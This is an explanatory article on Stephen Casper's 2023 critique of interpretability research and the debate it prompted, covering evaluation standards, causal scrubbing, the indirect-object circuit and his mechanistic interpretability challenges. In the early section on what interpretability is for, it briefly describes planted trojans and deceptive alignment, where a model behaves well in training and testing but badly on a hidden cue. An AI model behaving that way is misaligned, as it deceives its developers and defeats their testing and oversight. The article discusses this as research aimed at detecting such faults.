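# Stephen Casper's "Broad Critiques of Interpretability Research" (EIS III) and the replies to it

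## The post and the field it criticised

"Broad Critiques of Interpretability Research" is a blog post that Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published on 14 February 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep advanced AI systems safe. It is the third part of his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, or EIS III for short. The post is about interpretability research, which tries to describe, in terms people can understand and use, how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Casper argues that this research has produced thousands of papers but very few tools that engineers use on real systems. He mainly blames poor evaluation, saying that researchers seldom check whether an interpretation is true of the model, and even less often check whether anyone can do something useful with it.

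Casper himself worked in the field he was criticising. By his own account, the community he wrote for already believed interpretability was important.

### What interpretability is for

These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules such a program follows, so people can't simply read them off. They usually check a model on a test set, a collection of examples left out of its training. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Casper co-wrote, explains why a good score on a test set is weak reassurance. The test set rarely covers everything a model will encounter in use, and a model can pass for bad reasons, such as by exploiting a bias that the training and test data share. Interpretability gives people a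 way to look for faults without having to guess beforehand what they will be.

Safety researchers have a further reason to want this. In an interview with Filan (2023) for the podcast AXRP, Casper pointed to dangerous behaviour that shows up only on very unusual inputs. One example is a trojan, a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well throughout training and testing but badly once some cue arrives. A tester who never comes across the trigger or cue will see nothing wrong. Looking inside the model is one of the few approaches that might still reveal the problem.

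Casper (2023) slightly overstated the agreement among people who work on AI safety when he called the importance of interpretability "very uncontroversial" in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied under the post that the claim is debatable for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Greenblatt saw a plausible argument that nothing beyond training and running a model will turn out to matter.

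### Neurons, circuits and features

A neuron is a small unit of a network that takes in numbers from other units and outputs a number, called its activation. In a network that classifies images, one neuron might activate strongly on pictures of dogs. To guess what a neuron responds to, researchers can generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualization. If the image is a jumble of snouts and floppy ears, they can reasonably guess that the neuron responds to dogs.

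It is still only a guess. One way to test it is ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Räuker and colleagues, who use this same example, say that if the neuron detects dogs and no other neuron does, the network should get worse at recognising dogs without it. Unlike a picture, ablation intervenes on the network, so it can help to show that the neuron causes the behaviour rather than just being active at the same time.

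A circuit is a small set of connected parts that researchers think performs one task. In some image classifiers, for example, neurons that respond to short edges feed into neurons that respond to curves, and together they form a circuit for detecting curves.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active "features" out of a very large set. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, the key is a penalty during training that leaves only a very small fraction of the features active on many inputs. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. EIS III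 does not discuss sparse autoencoders, but much of the later argument about whether Casper was right concerns them.

### The field in early 2023

Casper opened by citing a database of 5,199 interpretability papers, a figure from Jacovi (2023), *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts for at least two of twenty keywords, added papers from existing reading lists, followed citations from there, and stopped at the end of 2022. The definition was deliberately broad, covering work on explaining any "AI" system, and the collection includes papers from medicine, law, psychology and philosophy. Research on the insides of neural networks, the main target of later posts in the sequence, can only be part of it. Jacovi also expected to have missed many less-cited papers. The size of the literature depends heavily on the counting method. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017),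 in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already reported more than 20,000 Google Scholar results for the preceding five years. Jacovi's count does support Casper's basic point that a lack of papers cannot explain the shortage of tools.

The survey by Räuker and colleagues is closer to his target. It covers more than 300 works, focusing on methods for interpreting the inside of a network, and sorts those methods by whether they explain single weights, neurons, groups of neurons, or the representations that a whole layer holds. Räuker and colleagues had already called the status quo "largely unproductive" and described cherry-picking, the habit of showing the examples that make a method look best, as "harmful and pervasive". They also noted that many of the successes so far in research on circuits involved toy models and a lot of work by human experts. A good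 part of EIS III restates this survey's discussion section more sharply for a different audience.

That audience was growing fast. In EIS I, Casper traced the safety community's interest back to the online journal Distill in 2017 and called 2022 "an inflection point". He named Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research, whose REMIX programme he saw largely as a way to bring new people into the work. His evidence for a surge within AI safety was mostly his own impression, as he acknowledged. Greenblatt objected to some of the description and would not have called ARC's work interpretability. But he and Casper largely agreed on the point that mattered most to Casper. Greenblatt thought it plausible that too much effort was already going into interpretability, and worried more about whether researchers were directing the work well than about how many there were.

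### The sequence around the post

EIS I, posted on 9 February 2023, announced a twelve-part series on the wide gap between interpretability research and engineering. Casper wrote there that the research was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", then admitted that the wording was bait. He was milder in conversation with Filan, saying that the lack of reliable tools was partly to be expected in so young a field and that he would never call basic research useless. He stressed engineering because powerful AI might arrive soon, most interpretability work in AI safety already leaned toward basic understanding, and practical applications give a much clearer signal of whether a field is making progress. He added that people had been making similar promises for basic research since about 2017, without remarkable progress.

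In an early reply, Greenblatt suggested that a research group might have a sound plan whose components do not all exist yet, in which case its lack of finished tools would prove little. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave the example of Anthropic, which was working on superposition (the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons) because circuits in language models are hard to study until someone understands it. This defence applies only to groups that can say what their plan is. Greenblatt thought it very common for people to work instead from a rough sense that "this sort of thing has to be helpful", and was somewhat worried that this would lead to a poor use of resources.

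The whole critique rests on a principle from *EIS II*, which Casper presents as a parable. It starts from a real incident in 2015, when users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a gifted mechanistic interpretability researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem responsible and backs her account with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the model as her account suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few black people are in it, and asks for a more representative set, and retraining mostly fixes the fault.

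The moral is to judge different classes of solution by the same standard. If the goal is to fix a fault, then circuit analysis, inspecting the dataset and a simple test score are competing methods, and an engineer should judge them all by how well they help fix it, not by how intricate or publishable they are.

The parable is weak evidence, since Casper wrote it so that Alice fails. The real case does not vindicate Bob either. One commenter pointed out that Google, at least as of 2018, had settled for a system that refused to label anything a gorilla. Another commenter challenged the principle itself, arguing that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except promise, but people judged them by a separate standard and most are now glad of it. This is a fair argument for funding an immature technology, but it does not help anyone choose a method for a safety check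 this year, which is the choice Casper's principle is about. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers are candid about which standard they want applied to their work.

Many of Casper's readers would have wanted to judge mechanistic interpretability by a separate standard, because it alone could catch a model that is deceiving its developers. Casper answered that AI can do immense harm without deception, and that other methods can also help against deception.

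*EIS III* applies this single standard to interpretability research in general, and later posts apply it to AI safety researchers in particular. In *EIS V*, Casper argues that these researchers had cut themselves off from neighbouring fields and were redoing existing work under new names. One commenter strongly agreed and named another line of research that the community seemed to have overlooked. *EIS VI* criticises mechanistic interpretability for cherry-picked results, toy problems, methods that depend on too much human labour, and a failure to do anything useful. Casper returned to the subject in May 2024 with *EIS XIII*, subtitled "Part 13 of 12". He had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. When the paper came out, he praised its experiments but judged that it fell short of his expectations.

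### Earlier critics

Most of the criticism in EIS III was not new in 2023, and Casper acknowledged this. He began the post with a reading list of seven critical works, five of them by other people.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas and that their reasons for wanting it were "diverse and occasionally discordant". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation mostly came down to "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of testing, from experts doing a real task down to proxy measures that involve no people. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, despite a large literature in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each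 other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for decisions such as parole, people should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and instead build models they can understand from the start. The philosopher Krishnan (2019) argued that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the problem itself hides other ways to reach that end.

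These works agree less than Casper suggested when he described them as part of a growing consensus that the field needs better evaluation. Miller was concerned with explanations for ordinary users, which matter little to an engineer looking for a trojan. Rudin's advice would leave circuit researchers much less to do if everyone could follow it. Krishnan doubted that using these systems responsibly always requires interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who come closest to Casper on evaluation, asked whether the lack of rigour should worry anyone and answered "yes and no". However, all five share a suspicion that researchers were calling things interpretable without saying what that was good for.

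Even the call for an engineer's standard had a precedent, though it is not on the reading list. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted researchers to treat their methods as diagnostic tools, like an X-ray, which can find a fracture without giving a doctor any general understanding of the patient. They asked researchers to test the methods on narrow, well-defined uses, and only after simpler diagnostics had failed.

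Casper's contribution was to apply this criticism to AI safety, where the most important faults may appear only on inputs that no tester has thought to try. He also made the criticism more demanding by arguing that an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. By this standard, intuition and ad hoc measurements are not enough to judge an interpretation, and methods have to compete on practical tasks. As an example, he offered a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools help people rediscover trojans.

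Casper co-wrote two of the works on the reading list, that benchmark and the survey by Räuker and colleagues. He discloses this, but it limits how much the list can support his argument. The five outside works date from 2016 to 2019, before most of the research on circuits, and are about machine learning in general. The list's support for the narrower charge that research on the insides of neural networks has been unproductive comes from Casper and his co-authors.

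## How an interpretation should be tested

Casper's argument starts from the lack of a known right answer to check an interpretation against. If a researcher reports that a neuron detects dogs, no independent record of the neuron's function exists to confirm it, because nobody designed the neuron. Careful work doesn't remove this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. In 2023 one team proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. This happened even though the task had an exact mathematical definition, which we can't expect to have for what a chatbot does.

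Because there is no known correct answer to check an interpretation against, Casper chooses to judge it by an engineer's standard of usefulness. People can reasonably object to this standard, since a false account of a network might still help someone repair it and a true account might have no use for years. Its advantage is that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, because the repair either works or fails.

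### The dog neuron

Casper ranks three standards of evidence (intuition, ad hoc measurement and engineering-relevant tasks) and illustrates them with a neuron whose feature visualization looks to him like dogs.

A researcher who announces a dog neuron after looking only at the picture is relying on intuition. Casper accepts this as a hypothesis and objects only when people treat it as a conclusion. Pictures can badly mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to images of random static. A method that generates the "optimal" image for that neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Casper cites two evaluation frameworks that nevertheless make intuition an official criterion by scoring explanations on "persuadability", which one of them defines as the user's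 subjective satisfaction or comprehension.

Suppose the researcher then runs many photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to anything else. This is a real measurement, and it could have come out the other way. Casper still calls it weak and ad hoc, because a neuron whose activity correlates with dogs may be doing something more complicated. He also objects that when every team invents its own measurements, each can pick one that makes its method look good. Some teams score a method on the same quantity they trained it to optimise. Casper admits that his own 2021 paper on grouping neurons into clusters has a version of this fault, because it used only proxy measures.

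Casper accepts only ablation as a test. It must worsen the network's performance on dogs and leave its performance on everything else unchanged, and the result must hold for dog pictures unlike those in the training data.

This last test from Casper is stricter than it looks, because a genuine dog neuron could fail it if a second one takes over. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, partly because models use redundant pathways. The test is lenient in another respect, since hardly anyone needs a classifier that can't recognise dogs. It counts as engineering only because the same knowledge would let someone make a more useful edit.

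### Cherry-picking and the best case

Casper's deeper worry is that relying on intuition will skew the field over time. He appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If researchers reward explanations that feel right, they will develop methods that work on mechanisms simple enough to grasp at a glance, and the faults that matter for safety may not be that simple. Cherry-picking adds a second bias. If one method gives excellent results for five neurons in a hundred and nonsense for the rest, while another gives passable results for all of them, the first looks better when each paper prints only its five best pictures. Someone looking for a hidden fault can't choose which neurons it involves, so Casper wants methods that do well in the average or worst case.

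Casper cites a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic as an example of evaluation by intuition in AI safety research. They altered a network to make its neurons easier to interpret, then tested the change by measuring how easily people could form hypotheses about those neurons, compared with the neurons of a control network. How easily people form a hypothesis doesn't show whether it is correct.

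His main example of cherry-picking is the well-known 2017 article on feature visualization by Olah and colleagues. Casper invited readers to compare the easily described images on its cover with random ones from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection. He showed several from a deep layer that were much murkier and, as someone who often works with such images, called them typical. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because his random images came from Inception-v4, a later network than the one Olah and colleagues had studied.

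Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people reference images for one feature map, a group of units that respond to the same pattern across an image. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With synthetic images made by the 2017 method, they were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the intended baseline, ordinary photographs that strongly activated the feature map, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

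Unlike the test by Elhage and colleagues, this one scored people's guesses against what the network did. Borowski and colleagues also compared feature maps hand-picked for being interpretable with randomly chosen ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. This complicates the charge of cherry-picking, since selection may make the pictures prettier without making them much more informative. The experiment was small, with 10 participants in its first part and 23 in its second, and it used photographs from the extremes of activation, where the choice is easiest.

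The result led Casper to ask why researchers who check their synthetic images against photographs don't just use the photographs. A commenter on EIS VI replied that the 2017 article had already answered this. It shows neurons that respond to similar photographs, and the synthetic images seem to reveal which aspect of the photographs each neuron responds to. A photograph of a dog on grass doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the dog or the grass. Casper accepted that feature visualization can add to what photographs show, and said he had never heard anyone claim it was simply better. He maintained that a test on a task would have made a much stronger case than the pictures did.

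### Four papers from NeurIPS

Casper wanted to show that weak evaluation was normal without cherry-picking examples, so he searched the titles of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, for "interpretability". He found four papers and judged that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling.

Kong and Chaudhuri measured how much individual training images influence the way a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate data, handles a test image. They first checked that an image counts as highly influential for itself, a test Casper called trivial. They then checked that influential images look similar to the test image, a test he said relied on intuition. They also used the method to detect anomalous inputs, but it did only slightly better than chance on average, and they did not compare it with any baseline.

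Arenas and colleagues introduced a logical language for stating properties of models. In their only experiments, they measured how long it took to check such statements on decision trees. Casper granted that they had set out to do theory, but agreed with a reviewer who wrote, "I can't imagine anyone using this for anything useful."

Pan and colleagues sped up an image model by having it skip redundant patches of an image, then used the remaining patches as a map of which parts are important to the model. They wrote that their maps were "obviously better" at interpreting parts of objects, but Casper looked at the maps and did not find this obvious. There is good reason not to trust judgments of such maps by eye. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers scrambled the parameters of trained networks and found that many methods for drawing such maps produced nearly the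 same maps as before. The maps largely followed edges in the image, which people find meaningful regardless of what the network is doing.

Ismail and colleagues trained networks to produce cleaner importance maps, and measured whether the maps covered all and only the features needed for classification. Casper accepted that this was quantitative, but objected that the measure was close to what the training optimised, that they compared it only with a random baseline, and that they ignored earlier work linking the same kind of training to better resistance against adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a model. This is his strongest example, because a practical test was available but not used.

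Four papers are very little evidence about a whole field. If half of all interpretability papers met Casper's standard, four drawn at random would still all fail about one time in sixteen. These four weren't drawn at random either, since a title search misses papers that say "interpretable" or "explaining", and it caught a theory paper that offered no tool to evaluate. Casper was also the only judge. The sample does protect him from the charge of picking easy targets, and the individual criticisms mostly hold up, but it can't show how common the problem is.

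### The tests Casper accepts

Casper would test a method by how well it helps people or automated processes do one of three things. The first is to predict how a model will handle out-of-distribution inputs, for instance by finding a trojan, as in the benchmark he co-wrote. The second is to control the model by editing it, for instance to remove a trojan without other damage. The third is to abandon the model and replace it with something simpler reverse-engineered from it, such as a short program or a decision tree. He says that these "logically partition the space" of approaches, since one can work with the inputs, work with the system or get rid of it.

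Casper's list does not include questions about a model's reasons, but it can cover them when they are tested as predictions about unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". The translation is acceptable, but the model may have assumed that doctors are men. Suppose someone finds a neuron that triggers the masculine form, and every doctor in the training data is male. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and only sentences that involve one without the other can show which.

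Other uses do fall outside Casper's three categories. Some researchers have extracted chess ideas from the program AlphaZero so that human players can learn them, which fits none of the three neatly. A person refused parole may be owed an explanation even if it helps nobody predict, edit or replace the model. Casper's categories cover everything an engineer might do to a network, but they leave out cases where the goal is to help someone understand something.

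### Causal scrubbing

A commenter on EIS III asked whether Casper had read Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, and called it an excellent example of evaluation by something other than intuition. *Causal Scrubbing*, which dates from 2022, starts from much the same criticism as Casper's, that researchers were relying on ad hoc checks and their own judgement.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by making changes that should not hurt the network's performance if the explanation is correct. In Redwood's illustration, a network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it checks whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the researcher's explanation, part A of the network handles the first number, part B handles the second, part D combines their answers, and part C is irrelevant. If so, A should carry the same information for the input (5, 6, 7)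 as for (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher should therefore be able to copy A's activation from one run into the other without affecting the result. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, and then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Causal scrubbing improves on the ablation in the dog example because it uses activations that the network produces on other inputs. Setting a neuron to zero can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes the resulting damage hard to interpret.

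Redwood Research tried it on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% meant performing as well as the untouched network and 0% meant performing no better than with shuffled labels. Their account of which parts mattered scored 88% with one set of details added, 84% with another and 72% with both. They also tested the standard explanation of induction, a language model's ability to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. A simple version recovered 35% of performance, and they had to let information flow through several extra routes to reach 86%.

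Casper called causal scrubbing exciting but named some pitfalls in EIS V. It can only be as good as the hypotheses it tests, and a hypothesis that is too general makes it imprecise. At the extreme, someone who claims that every part of the network matters permits no swaps and gets a perfect score. He was also wary of using it to search for explanations by finding parts that can be scrubbed away, which he regarded as a form of compression. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues had made networks with random weights perform a task solely by deleting weights. A piece of a network that does a task in isolation may therefore not be what does it in the full network. When a commenter asked why such a piece shouldn't generalise to new inputs, Casper conceded that it might, and said his point was about the difference between the piece in isolation and the piece within the full network.

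Redwood had already listed further weaknesses. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other, the same difficulty as with doctors and men. It can also accept an explanation that leaves out something important, such as a second circuit that suppresses the first on certain inputs.

The most damaging doubts about the method came later, from the people who developed it. A few months after publication, one of them admitted having no clear idea what the percentages meant, or whether a middling score meant an explanation was mostly right or useless. The proposed remedy was to judge explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later retrospective, Buck Shlegeris wrote that the negative results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards,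 and that people working with model internals should measure performance on downstream tasks. This is very close to Casper's position, even though the people who reached it had built the best available alternative.

Others found the method more useful. One commenter reported that an explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic did quite well when tested this way, and that two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to puzzles Casper had set. Geiger (2025) has since united causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other techniques in one mathematical theory. Shared definitions make results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough to act on.

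### The defence of qualitative research

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn defended the kind of observation and description that Casper distrusts. They did not address him, but their essay is the best answer to his first complaint.

They argue that young sciences are usually qualitative. Biologists saw cells long before doctors counted white blood cells, and chemists recorded spectral lines long before Bohr's theory explained them. Most scientists train in mature fields, where everyone knows what to measure. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement, and even the idea that models contain "features" is open to dispute, so a single number can hide important differences. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that look very different on a graph but have nearly the same mean, standard deviation and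 correlation.

Numbers are most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses, and Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions. They suspect that summary statistics remain popular partly because they are easy to plot and defend. They complain that in some papers, researchers define a metric, assert that it represents the property of interest and then measure it very carefully, even though the assertion is the weak point. While developing a variant of sparse autoencoders, Olah and Jermyn were themselves misled by promising summary statistics until they inspected the features.

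To separate good qualitative work from wishful thinking, they propose looking for "the signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Their examples are Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the weights connecting curve detectors in an image network. Cherry-picking doesn't invalidate such a finding, since Hooke's cells would be real even if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and not reported them. They don't accept importance maps as evidence of this kind, because the structure in the map may come from the photograph. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

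Much of this agrees with Casper. Both sides distrust ad hoc metrics, and the failed autoencoder variant is as good an example as any of his. They disagree about what to do instead, and the signal of structure supports less than it might seem to. Olah and Jermyn write that people could argue about the interpretation of the curve detectors but that something is clearly there. Casper's complaint, however, was about interpretations. Hooke could be certain that he had seen something without knowing what a cell does, but an engineer deciding whether a model is safe needs to know what the observed structure does. The essay makes a good case for looking first, and for looking again when a number seems too good, but it offers no way to tell when an explanation is ready to rely on.

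### Standards in 2026

Casper's demand has since become common. In 2025 he joined researchers from several leading laboratories in a review of the field's open problems, which covers the use of benchmarks to validate interpretability methods. His 2023 remark that meaningful benchmarking was "almost nonexistent" is now out of date. Barez and colleagues list four benchmarks that test, among other things, whether methods find the components that cause a behaviour and whether they can steer a model towards a given concept.

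In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted standards for evaluation. The current faults they list resemble those in EIS III: carefully selected examples, missing baselines, and explanations that persuade people without being faithful to the model. They propose scoring every method on five dimensions: whether it identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its findings stay stable when irrelevant details change, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can understand and use the result. The last dimension includes Casper's standard as "debugging utility", which is the chance that someone fixes an error with the explanation minus the chance that they fix it without one. The other four mostly measure whether an explanation is true, so the proposal puts less weight on usefulness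 than Casper did. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that testing all five takes a lot of resources and that any pass mark may be arbitrary.

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues called for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judged that many current ones fall short. One example is a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to represent a model's refusal to answer. Researchers found it using chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Fazl Barez is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

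Some researchers are now running the kind of test Casper asked for. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of surprising behaviour by language models and found the causes by editing the prompts and seeing what changed. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of those edits. Agents with tools that read a model's internal activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

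## Whether small-scale and exploratory work leads to useful tools

In EIS III, Casper complained that researchers had demonstrated many tools only on small networks, such as ones that read handwritten digits, or small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that solve toy problems. Such networks have few important uses. When one is useful, Casper would often follow Rudin's advice and replace it with a model people can understand from the start. He accepted that small experiments usually have to come first, but saw little direct value in them without a realistic path to large systems.

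Casper also objected to how much human work the methods require, especially in mechanistic interpretability. He wanted people to screen machine-generated interpretations, or perhaps to play no part.

Finally, he complained that researchers mostly study tools one at a time. He contrasted this with the progress of image classifiers in the 2010s, which came from combining improvements such as batch normalization, residual connections and better optimisers. In his own trojan benchmark, people did best overall when they saw the output of all nine methods together. But the comparison with image classifiers leaves out the shared accuracy score that made those improvements easy to combine. Researchers could add one and see whether the score rose. Interpretability had no such score in 2023, so finding better combinations depended on better evaluation.

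### Explaining a network as writing a program

In EIS V and VI, Casper argues that mechanistic interpretability relies on small models and heavy labour because mechanistic explanations are hard to propose. Explaining a network this way requires proposing an account of its computation and then testing it. He thought testing might be manageable with help from causal scrubbing, but proposing the account is harder because it amounts to writing a program that does what the network does.

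Computer scientists have long tried to automate this kind of work. In program synthesis, a machine writes a program from a description of a task or from examples of inputs and outputs. Casper argued that such methods fail on large problems. Even translation between Python and Java, which are much easier for people to read than a network's weights, was only partly automatic and relied on many hand-written rules.

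This difficulty is easy to miss in toy tasks because the researcher can guess the program in advance. Casper noted that the circuits for detecting curves do so by combining edges, as anyone would expect. He compared induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence, to a two-state machine that looks for a match and then copies whatever came next. But people use neural networks for problems they can't write a program for, and he expected the failures of advanced AI to have mechanisms that nobody would guess. He concluded that automating the search for hypotheses was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise.

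That conclusion is too strong. A commenter on EIS V found the equivalence with program synthesis possible "but far from obvious". A commenter on EIS VI thought full automation too high a bar and suggested letting human labour grow very slowly with network size, for instance logarithmically. If every doubling in size added one day of work, a network a thousand times larger would need about ten extra days. The suggestion doesn't explain how to achieve this, but it fits Casper's own proposal that people should screen hypotheses. His evidence about translation is also dated, because it rested partly on a 2020 language model, and such models have since become far better at writing code. The point about toy tasks still holds, because success on a problem with a guessable answer is weak evidence that a method would find an answer nobody can guess.

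### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Casper's best example comes from a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this and described its rule in three steps: find all the names so far, remove any that appear twice (John), and output the one that remains (Mary).

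Casper tried a different sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a gift of roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the rule removes both and outputs "Alice". Casper checked that GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie", so the model must be doing something here that the published rule doesn't describe.

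One sentence shows that Wang and colleagues explained a narrower ability than "identifying indirect objects" suggests, though it can't show that the circuit is wrong about the sentences they studied. An engineer who used the rule to predict the model's behavior would make mistakes on ordinary English. Casper still praised their ablation tests and said that, of the circuit papers he discussed, theirs came closest to competitive engineering work.

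He was also suspicious of how researchers choose such tasks. If they try many and write up the one that yields a tidy circuit, the result will make networks look more orderly than they are. The papers he criticised in EIS VI did not explain how the tasks were chosen, so readers couldn't rule this out. When other researchers presented work on how a model chooses between "a" and "an", Casper asked in a comment why they had picked that task, which seemed to him "quite convenient to probe for".

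### Why the tools might not exist yet

In EIS VI, Casper says that researchers "absolutely" need to do exploratory work, including work with toy models, and that engineers do it all the time. But he objects to it taking up most of the effort in mechanistic interpretability. He also asks people who do it to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical, and to consider working on any missing steps themselves.

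Greenblatt's comments under EIS I gave three possible reasons for the lack of useful tools. Researchers may have a sound but unfinished plan, they may have only a rough sense that the work has to help, or they may be in the field because it is interesting, prestigious or paid. Casper found an unfinished plan plausible but knew of nobody who had written one out, and asked for examples. Greenblatt offered ARC, while admitting that it had published too little for outsiders to judge, and hoped that Redwood would move towards a clear plan or directly useful techniques.

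Nanda's example was Anthropic's work on superposition, and Lawrence Chan, another researcher, explained why that problem had to be tackled first. The standard approach treats each concept as a direction in a network's internal activity. Chan said that in real models with more than one layer of ordinary neurons, superposition stops this approach "almost entirely". He properly answers Casper's request, since he identifies the missing component and explains what it would make possible. Outsiders can also use his answer to check on progress later.

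Other commenters appealed to the history of science. One wrote under EIS V that solving toy problems had often led to theories that help with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can prove useful in unpredictable ways. Casper replied that he had "no qualms" about the history, but that toy problems in this field are qualitatively easier than real ones. He compared the approach to trying to automate programming by having people write simple search algorithms. He added that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend towards this in about six years of research on circuits.

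The argument resumed in August 2023 in replies to an even more sweeping critique, Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand, so asking for a route to impact is the wrong way to judge new science. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability, which is close to Casper's complaint about the share of effort.

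### The challenge to mechanists

Casper tried to settle part of the dispute with a contest. In EIS VII he published two small networks, each trained to sort inputs into two classes by a rule he kept secret, and asked people to recover the rule and explain the mechanism. He believed a solution would be the AI safety community's first mechanistic explanation of a task the researchers had not picked themselves. He also thought a method that failed on these networks was unlikely to do much for safety.

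Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles within months, spending about 24 working hours on the basic solution to each. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (June 2023), Casper admitted that he had expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for longer.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had chosen one picture of a "1" and measured how far every other image was from it, pixel by pixel. Images at a small or large distance went into the first class and those at a medium distance into the second. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that responded to images like the "1", 31 that responded to images like its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. If either of the first two groups responded strongly, the network put the image in the first class. Their explanation used similarity instead of distance, but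 the two are equivalent for pixels that are purely black or white. They then tested the explanation with causal scrubbing. When they swapped activations in every way the explanation allowed, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Casper called Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The win is slightly awkward by his own principle of judging all methods together, because one person found the rule just by experimenting with the model, without looking inside. That person used the picture of the "1", which Casper had given entrants as a hint. Casper regretted the hint, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. Their solution also answers his complaint about studying tools one at a time, since it combined feature visualization, ablation, a statistical summary of the neurons' activity and causal scrubbing.

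The second network, a one-layer transformer, labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The labelling rule added and subtracted points based on which side of two curves a pair fell on, a remainder after division by eight and, in some cases, the pair's position relative to a diagonal line. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this rule. They argued that nobody could, because the network had memorised the rough shapes of the two regions and filled in the gaps from nearby points. In their account, the network applies two filters to each pair and labels it 1 only if it passes both.

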